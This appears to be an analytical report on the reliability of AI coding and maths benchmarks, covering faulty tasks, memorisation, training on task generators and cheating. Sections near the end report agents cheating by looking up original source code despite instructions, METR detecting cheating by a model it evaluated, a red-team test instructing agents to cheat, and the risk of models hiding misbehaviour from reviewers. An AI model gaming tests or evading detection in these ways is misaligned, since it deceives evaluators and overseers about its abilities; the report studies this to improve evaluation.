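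Running each test twice, as ProgramGym does, removes tests whose results change often but misses most rare failures. Two runs of a test that fails 0.05% of the time will disagree only about once in a thousand checks. Running the entire test set on the reference program many times is more effective. In the example with independent failures, each full run would have a 63% chance of revealing at least one unstable test.

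Under this rule, each added test may catch a wrong program that would otherwise have passed, but it may also reject every correct program.

### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a problem reported on GitHub and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent must write its own fix, called a patch, that passes tests it can't see, including those the developers added with their fix.

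The original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In 2024 it released the 500 that seemed sound under the name SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

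| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a right solution doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, the agent has to make the tool pyreverse recognise Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. The description doesn't mention it, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the developers fixed three problems at once and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

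The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only the 138 that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, a little above the best score at the time. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. Thin tests in particular would be hard to find by auditing tasks that a model often failed, because they tend to make tasks easier to pass.

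OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks also drawn from the history of software projects, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers, five per task, separately judged 249 to be broken.

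The best models had already reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, though the highest possible score would be about 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were.

Thin tests explain some of these passes, since they let incomplete solutions through. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. That still leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, depending on whose count is used, on tasks with faults that should have made them harder, such as overly strict tests or missing information. The models may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered the original code. A pass on a broken task is therefore poor evidence of programming ability.

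### Errors in hand-written mathematics problems

Automatic collection probably caused many of the faults in SWE-bench. A program selected the tasks, and the developers had written the descriptions and tests for their own work together, not to examine someone who had never seen their solution. But FrontierMath's problems also turned out to contain many errors, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them.

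On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A full human review followed, and in June Epoch AI released a corrected version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
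|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. Marking right answers as wrong would have this effect if it lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

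FrontierMath's error rate is higher than the estimate for SWE-bench Pro, but this doesn't establish that people make more mistakes than automatic methods, because few people can check a research-level mathematics problem and the audits defined faults differently. The comparison does show that writing tasks by hand doesn't guarantee quality. When a generator causes the faults, fixing one rule can repair every task that depends on it, whereas Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath one problem at a time.

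### Adding tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find wrong solutions that HumanEval's tests had missed. ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs from each reference solution. A program then made small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, until it had about a thousand more. EvalPlus used differential testing, which means it ran the tested model's code and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared their outputs. Before the comparison, people rewrote the faulty reference solutions. For about half the tasks, they also added rules to exclude invalid inputs, because a correct solution could fail on an input it was never meant to handle.

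The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had tied with ChatGPT, fell only to 64.6% and moved slightly ahead. These models are now outdated, but the experiment shows how many wrong solutions about ten tests per task can miss.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of tests that would work nearly as well, and tried several ways of choosing them.

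| Tests chosen to | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same branches of the code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch the same deliberately planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Catch the same wrong solutions by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Do all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen only to cover the same code as the full set missed most of the wrong solutions that the full set caught. Builders of program-reimplementation benchmarks rely heavily on a similar measure, line coverage, so their tests may also miss wrong solutions. The result suggests that they could improve by collecting wrong programs from earlier attempts and checking that the tests reject each one.

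Adding tests to SWE-bench is harder because its tasks involve whole software projects. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o find the right place in a project for new tests and write them, for an average of $1.60 per task. They ran the tests on the developers' fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been inadequate.

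In one task, for example, a function that fits a curve to pairs of values has to handle missing data. The original test removed both values of a pair. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only one value was missing.

Yu and colleagues found thin tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the earlier human review. They also found a problem in the software that reads the test results. If a test's record ran over two lines, the software could read a comment as the test's name and miss the real name. After fixing both problems, they identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite.

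These corrections changed 11 of 45 places on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite one. Many places changed because the agents' scores were so close together that small changes in score could reorder them. On the Verified leaderboard, the top agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied.

The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, so it can find false passes but not tasks whose tests wrongly fail every agent. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the opposite bias because it covered tasks that a model often failed. To estimate the overall error rate fairly, reviewers would need to check both passes and failures on a random sample of tasks.

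### Checks on the whole benchmark

Zhu and colleagues turned known problems like these into a checklist for benchmarks that test agents. It covers whether an agent needs the ability being tested to pass a task, whether a pass means the agent completed the task, and whether the builders report the remaining weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in how tasks were set up, seven had faults in how those tasks were scored, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

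One easy check is to run an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, agents handle customers' requests, and 38% of the airline tasks are requests that they should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring counted such a task as solved if the booking records stayed the same. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o had scored.

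Generating many tests doesn't help if they all miss the same kind of error. KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics chips. It tested them on random numbers but never changed the size of the data or its arrangement in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and uses the delay to work out what the database contains. CVE-Bench had counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Fixing this and other faults reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The researchers used the checklist to decide where to look, but they still had to run experiments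 to find each fault and measure its effect.

#### What AI reviewers add

AI assistance makes audits cheaper, and in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath it helped uncover faults the builders had missed. But the AI reviewers seem to undercount faults. In SWE-bench Pro, the agents judged thin tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. In FrontierMath, the first AI-assisted pass flagged about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%.

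Reviewers who focus on the tasks that models fail may mistake a very hard task for a faulty one, and removing it would inflate scores. Epoch AI reduced this risk by having people review the flags and by correcting 135 problems while removing only 12.

#### Proof that someone can pass

Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic solver that completes each task, to show that the task and its scoring work. This catches many impossible puzzles and broken environments, but not overly strict tests, because the known solution may contain the exact detail that the tests require. For example, the developers' fix for pyreverse passes because it includes the function `get_annotation`, which the tests check for. A solution by someone who has seen only what the agent sees is much stronger evidence.

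MirrorCode has the same limit. A reference program with stable output will always pass its own tests, but this doesn't show that an agent could discover everything the tests check. Epoch AI says it knows that the tasks provide enough information to be fair. The June results support this directly for the 17 programs that an agent had rebuilt perfectly, but not for the other eight, which include gotree. A perfect rebuild is convincing evidence of fairness only if the agent worked out the program's behaviour during the task rather than remembering it from the original source code.

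## High scores without the skill: memorisation, practice on the generator and cheating

An agent can pass every test of a sound task without having the skill the task is meant to measure. Its model may remember the original code or have trained on very similar tasks, or the agent may have cheated. Each problem needs a different defence. For example, a newly created task prevents a model from recalling the answer, but the model may still have practised on many similar tasks.

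### Remembering the task

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Puzzle generators largely avoid it, because a new seed usually produces a puzzle that nobody has published. MirrorCode lacks this protection because its target programs are open-source, and AI companies train their models on a great deal of open-source code. An agent can't read the source code of a target program such as gotree during the task, but Epoch AI thinks models were probably trained on it.

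Remembering a program's code could help an agent even when it has to write in another language, as it must in at least five of the six tasks based on each public program. For example, a programmer who knows how gotree treats an unusual date can reproduce that behaviour in Ada without copying any of the code.

*ProgramBench* reports an experiment on memorisation in which agents could not use the original program's language. Agents normally choose their own language, and they had picked the original one in half of all attempts. Under the restriction, the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell, three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. But the share of attempts using Python also rose from 36% to 51%, and some models may simply be better at Python. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the Claude models' usual score came from memory.

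#### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI systems rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

If the screen works, these results show that a model can succeed without memorising a program and can fail despite having memorised it. They don't show how much memorisation helps. The following invented figures are consistent with both findings and with the 17 programs that models had rebuilt perfectly by June:

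| Screen result | Programs | Rebuilt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of memorisation | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Signs of memorisation | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Here every model failed on six programs that passed the screen and on two memorised ones, yet models did much better on the memorised programs overall. Even real figures would be hard to interpret. Popular programs have more copies online, so models are more likely to memorise them, but these programs may also be larger and harder to rebuild. The two rows could therefore show equal success rates even if memorisation helped.

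Keeping three of the programs private prevents a company from training a model on their tests. But if these programs are open-source like the others, models may have seen their code anyway. Three programs are also too few for a useful comparison with the public ones, because a solve rate of 50% on three unrelated programs has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

### Recall tests on SWE-bench

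Researchers have studied memorisation more closely on SWE-bench, where every task comes with the developers' own fix. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw neither the code nor a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Source of the tasks | Correct file | Correct file, if the report mentions no file |
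|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer bugs in the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. They don't quite match its text, which gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but the drop is large either way.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and also know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The second conclusion is safer, because the evidence for memorised tasks could have other explanations. Engineers selected the Verified tasks for quality, so the bug reports in them may be clearer and the right file easier to guess. Newer bugs may involve files that didn't exist when the model was trained. And a programmer who knows a project well can often name the right file for a bug they have never seen.

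Another of their tests comes closer to measuring memory of the fix itself. They deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked the model to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer bugs in the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

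Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before a fix and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The lowest figure was 11.7%, for o3-mini. Some of these passages may be short and obvious, and they report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so it's unclear how often a model would match an unfamiliar fix by chance.

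A newer study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), showed models each bug report piece by piece, starting with the most general information. After each round, experts checked the model's answer for details it hadn't yet been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The second figure matters more for scores, because knowing the fix is much more useful than knowing the rest of the bug report.

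There is also some evidence that memorisation helps models pass the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description left out. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

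Memorisation probably matters less on MirrorCode than on SWE-bench. A SWE-bench fix may be only a few lines long, so a model could remember the whole answer, whereas gotree, one of the MirrorCode programs, has 16,000 lines. But a MirrorCode agent must pass every test, so remembering how the original program handles one rare case could make a near-perfect solution pass.

### What recall tests can miss

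Most recall tests look for matching text. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check hardware designs, hid two passages from each of 60 specifications and asked four models to fill them in. The models could rarely do so, which is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the wording, but weaker evidence that they hadn't seen similar designs.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) looks for copying in successful solutions instead. When the task was to write tests for existing code, an agent's tests and the reference tests typically had only about 10% of their added lines in common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench problems for memorisation and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores.

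A model can also remember what a piece of code does and write it differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorisation. A screen that only compares text could miss it and clear a MirrorCode program whose behaviour the model knows well. The paper compares two versions of the model Olmo-3-32B, one from before it was trained on certain code and one from after. Outsiders can't usually do this with commercial models, because they would need a version that had never seen the code.

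Changing the task avoids this problem. *Memorize or Generalize?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites programming problems so that they are about as hard as before but have a different correct answer. A model that fails because it gives something close to the old answer is relying on memory.

This approach would suit MirrorCode. The builders could edit gotree so that one command sorts its results in a new order, update the documentation, and run the edited program to get new expected outputs. An agent that tried the command would see the new order, so one that still used the old order would probably be relying on memory of the original program. Editing would take some work, but the expected outputs would still come from running a program.

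### Practising on the generator

A generator that makes new test tasks can also make training tasks, which *ProgramBench* mentions as an advantage of its pipeline.

Such practice can raise benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 attempt ProgramGym's tasks, selected attempts by the share of tests they passed, and trained Qwen3.8-27B on the selected attempts. They tested Qwen on ProgramBench before and after training, using Claude Code as the scaffold both times. The share of tests it passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%.

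The training tasks didn't include any repositories used by existing coding benchmarks, so Qwen hadn't practised on ProgramBench's own programs. The gain of 8 percentage points is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the change in score varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change over 200 tasks would have a standard error of about 2 points.

The other results are less impressive:

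| Scaffold | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tests passed | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| Claude Code | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Program-Agent | Tests passed | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| Program-Agent | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | 5.5% | 4.5% |

With Claude Code, the number of nearly complete programs fell from seven to three. These counts are too small to show that training made Qwen worse at finishing programs, but they are no evidence that it got better.

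With Program-Agent, the scaffold that alternates between coding and review, training added only half a percentage point. The trained model passed 43.5% of the tests after one round of coding and 56.3% after five. Training and extra rounds may therefore fix much the same weakness, perhaps that the agent explores too little or stops too soon. If so, training taught Qwen a useful habit that a better scaffold can supply without training.

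#### A real skill or a narrow one

Qwen improved on programs it hadn't practised on, so it learnt more than the answers to particular tasks. But ProgramBench closely resembles ProgramGym, and AI agents wrote most of the tests for both. Qwen may have learnt which options such tests tend to cover, or that error messages matter. Those habits help on ProgramBench but may be of little use to someone who needs new software.

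Yang and colleagues' main experiments use only ProgramBench, so they don't show how far the skill extends. Testing the model on less similar tasks, both before and after training, would help. MirrorCode differs slightly, since it prescribes the language, compares the complete output and lets agents see most of the tests. Fixing bugs in an existing project would differ more, as would writing a program from a customer's description, with no original to copy. If scores rose on all of these, the training would have improved the model's programming in general, but if they rose only on MirrorCode, it would have improved the model's ability to rebuild existing programs. If bug fixing got worse, the model would have gained one skill at the expense of another.

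Practice isn't cheating, and a model that has learnt to rebuild programs can do so for a user as well as for a benchmark. But its score can mislead people who compare it with the score of a model that hasn't practised, or who take it as a sign of broader ability.

Private tasks don't solve this problem, because a company can practise on similar tasks without knowing what is in the private set. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham said that someone at an AI company might happen to buy a training environment that looks a lot like a hidden benchmark, since it's hard to come up with an original idea. He would keep tests of general reasoning moderately secret and low-profile, so that companies don't concentrate on them. He thought companies had done this to some extent with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

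### Getting the score by a forbidden route

An agent can also get a high score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines roughly as exploiting a flaw in the test environment or doing something the task forbids. Cheating may take skill, but not the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Cheating can be common when the environment allows it. *ProgramBench* normally blocks internet access, but in one experiment it gave four models access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges reviewed each attempt. A majority of the judges found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most violations, the model looked up the original source code. GPT-5 mini's rate may be low partly because it did so little, averaging 15 calls per task in the main experiment, compared with 475 for Sonnet.

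These percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. The builders decided to keep the internet blocked, which is more reliable than trying to detect every violation afterwards.

#### MirrorCode's red-team test

MirrorCode also relies mainly on preventing cheating. Epoch AI ran a red-team test, a deliberate attack to find a system's weaknesses, by telling agents to cheat. None succeeded with the current scaffold.

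This is a demanding test because the agents had explicit instructions to look for weaknesses, while in a normal attempt they should be trying to write the program. But it can't prove that cheating is impossible. If 100 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate for cheating could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about three of the 90 attempts behind a leaderboard score would succeed, which could raise the score by as much as 3 percentage points. A more capable model might also find a weakness that earlier ones missed, so Epoch AI would need to repeat the test as models improve.

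#### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
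| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its solve rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if it counts as success. The simplified formula used earlier would give time horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours, respectively.

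None of these methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, and counting it as success overestimates the model if it couldn't have solved them all. Excluding the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when it gets stuck. In Sol's case, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

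METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so with different instructions, Sol might have cheated less and METR might have obtained a clearer estimate.

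A few such attempts would affect MirrorCode's leaderboard less. Each is worth 1.1 percentage points, so four would change a model's score by at most 4.4 points. But an agent could score 100% if it found a method that worked on every task.

### What each defence covers

| Defence | Remembered tasks | Practice on similar tasks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Very effective for puzzles, but not available for existing programs | No protection | No protection against attacks on the scoring |
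| Private tasks | Hide the tests, though the source code may be public | Little protection | No protection |
| Recall tests | Find remembered text, but may miss remembered behaviour | No protection | No protection |
| Isolation | No protection | No protection | Blocks the routes that the builders thought of |
| Transcript review | May show an agent using details it never looked up | No protection | Finds cheating that leaves visible signs |

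Transcript review is the most flexible of these defences because it can reveal problems the builders didn't expect, but it's hard to do well. A MirrorCode attempt can last a week, so people would need AI judges to read most of the transcript, and ProgramBench's judges often disagreed about much shorter attempts. An agent may also hide what it is doing. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, but warned that a future model that appeared to behave better might only have learnt to avoid detection.

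None of the five defences does much about practice on the generator. Benchmark builders could ask companies what their models have trained on, but they would have to trust the answer. A more independent check is to give the models a different kind of task that needs the same skill and see whether they keep their ranking.

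## What a score on generated tasks says about other work

A model can pass every MirrorCode test using only what it worked out during the task, and its score can still be a poor guide to how well it would do a programmer's job. Whether the score is good evidence of that ability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychology. Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly, so they need evidence that a questionnaire measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks and defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question.

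A score can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. A high MirrorCode score is good evidence that a model can rebuild command-line programs, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the people who wrote them. Bean and colleagues list several aspects of validity, and MirrorCode does better on some than on others.

| Aspect | What it requires | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The test looks like a measure of the ability | Good, since agents write whole working programs |
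| Content validity | The tasks cover every important part of the ability | Good for programming to an exact specification, poor for software work in general |
| Ecological validity | The test resembles real settings | Mixed, since the programs are real but few people need an exact copy of one |
| Predictive validity | The score predicts later performance | Unknown without results from real projects |
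| Convergent and discriminant validity | The score agrees with tests of the same ability, and less with tests of others | Needs results for many models on several benchmarks |

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least partly. The reviewers agreed only moderately on such questions, so the percentages are approximate.

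### What MirrorCode leaves out

Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to programs the models have never seen. The models' successes on programs that passed the memorisation screen support this modest claim. But an agent rebuilding an unfamiliar program under MirrorCode's conditions would still have a working copy, documentation and sample tests. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski described the question behind the benchmark as whether AI can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do.

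In most software projects, someone first has to decide what to build. *ProgramBench* compares running the reference program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. The program is much easier to work with because its output is immediate and consistent, while a manager may not have thought about the case, may disagree with a colleague, or may change the plan after seeing a first version. A good programmer also sometimes persuades the manager to drop a feature, which MirrorCode agents never have to do.

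A MirrorCode task also ends when the agent submits its program. Nobody has to fix the program a year later or add a feature that the original design didn't allow for. Burnham suggested on the podcast that the larger programs require some architectural taste, because a badly organised program becomes unmanageable as it grows. This is plausible, but bad organisation lowers the score only if it stops the agent from passing the tests before the budget runs out. The agent works alone, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would explain its choices to colleagues or notice that someone else was changing the same file.

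### Work without a cheap answer key

These gaps arise because builders can produce tasks in large numbers only if they can also score the answers quickly and easily, and a lot of work can't be scored that way. A computer can immediately check whether a program prints the right tree, but finding out whether a new booking system suits a hospital's staff may take months, and the staff may not agree.

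This is a selection effect, and adding more or harder tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week on precisely specified tasks that a program can check, and 60% on everything else. An AI system that can do 90% of the checkable work and 20% of the rest can do 48% of the job. It would score 90% on a benchmark made only of checkable tasks. If its success rate on the rest then doubled to 40%, it could do 60% of the job, but its score would stay at 90%.

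Benchmark builders sometimes state what they had to exclude. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) has agents rebuild 54 real web and mobile applications by using them as a person would, and scores the results against 1,446 hidden requirements. It leaves out any behaviour that can't be reproduced on a single machine, although much modern software depends on services that run elsewhere. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is similarly restricted to unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify, constraints that Burnham called "admittedly somewhat unnatural".

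Repairing faulty tasks can make the selection stronger. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that problem reports and code changes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges, so they don't always make clean, isolated tasks. A benchmark builder can make the scoring fairer by writing a complete description or dropping the task, but either fix removes the part of the work in which a programmer finds out what is wanted.

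Training probably adds to the effect, because companies can use the same easily produced answer keys to score practice attempts. AI systems may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of work that are easiest to put into a benchmark.

People can judge work that has no answer key. Burnham mentioned the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs in which human graders decide whether the client would probably have accepted the AI system's result. Adamczewski said that human grading used to be far too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand tasks, but might make sense when there is only one output and running the benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars. Four hours of grading by an engineer at $250 an hour would add $1,000 to an attempt like the $2,600 one on MirrorCode.

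### The podcast debate on benchmarks and reality

Burnham and Adamczewski disagreed about how much this should worry people. Burnham argued that if a model solves a benchmark without having been trained on the test itself, one can safely claim that it will solve similar tasks. GPQA showed that models could answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but it could not show how much they would help a working scientist. He therefore wants builders to choose tasks that matter in themselves, so that nobody has to generalise very far. He thinks MirrorCode meets this standard, because a company deciding how many engineers it needs would want to know whether AI can write software to a precise specification.

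Adamczewski accepted the claim but asked what counts as a similar task. He said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer GPQA-style questions to affect the economy much more than it did when models scored about 50%. His other example was GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from a wide range of professional work. He recalled that its paper presents it as something like a leading indicator of automation, but he didn't see the high scores fully reflected in productivity statistics. He blamed part of his surprise on his own naivety, but he also suspected that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, and that even improved benchmarks will therefore keep leading people to expect too much.

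Burnham replied that GDPval's tasks are very self-contained. The model gets the documents it needs and usually returns a single document. He therefore thought high scores should mean that people can give a model a report that would take them less than a day to write, not that whole occupations will disappear. Being able to delegate such reports matched his own experience.

His rule is sound, but it doesn't help much with borderline cases. ProgramBench looks very similar to MirrorCode, yet Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench. Predicting the ProgramBench result from the MirrorCode score would have been badly wrong, whichever difference between the two benchmarks is responsible. Adamczewski's examples are weaker evidence for a general pattern, because they are a few surprises he remembered, and productivity statistics may lag behind a technology that companies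 are still learning to use.

Clark draws a much broader conclusion from MirrorCode. He writes that very capable agents may be able to recreate whatever they interact with, and so "bootstrap their own form of industrial civilization" from access to ours. But a command-line program is unusually convenient to copy, because an agent can run thousands of experiments on it for almost no money, and a failed experiment breaks nothing. Someone trying to copy a steelworks or a chip factory would have neither advantage.

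### The code behind a passing score

Exact-output scoring also doesn't measure how a program produces its output, even for the kind of task MirrorCode covers. *ProgramBench* compares the agents' code with the originals for 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests.

| Median per program | Original | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Files | 15 | 3 |

The agents tended to put everything into a few files and to write fewer, longer functions. The successful programs by Opus 4.7 had a median of 39 functions, while the originals had 133. Changing one feature is usually easier in a project with clearly separated parts. Less code isn't necessarily worse, though. Some of the missing code probably belongs to missing features, since these programs could fail up to a quarter of their tests and still count as successful, and the originals may contain code that no test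 reaches. Like MirrorCode, ProgramBench gives no credit for speed.

#### Extending one's own program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build on their own code. In one of the 36 problems, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add, in order, support for two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and support for three further languages. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python has to redo much of it. The problems have 196 stages in total, and at each one the agent gets a new description and its earlier code, but not the hidden tests.

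They measured how far the complexity of a program gathers in a few overgrown functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code).

CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every "if". Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds its next feature to the big function, bringing it to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, the function's mass rises to 30 × √144 = 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

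Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and had 2.3 times the share of redundant or duplicated lines. No agent completed any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without that request.

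Agents passed the tests of core features at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. The later stages may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that messy code caused the failures. The comparison with human projects is also uneven, because under the standard instructions agents only had to solve the problem, while people who run a public project expect others to read the code.

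SlopCodeBench automatically scores some of the work that MirrorCode leaves out. Its problems are written by hand, but MirrorCode could add a similar test based on existing software. An agent could rebuild an old release of a program, then update its own code to match a newer one. Each release would supply its own expected outputs.

Efficiency is even easier to add. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild digital circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, and can earn credit for power use, speed and size only after their version passes every test. Only 12.0% of attempts passed every test, or 14.8% when the agents also knew what the circuit and each pin were for.

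#### Would maintainers accept it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a more direct check on code that passes tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of SWE-bench's projects without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted an agent's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

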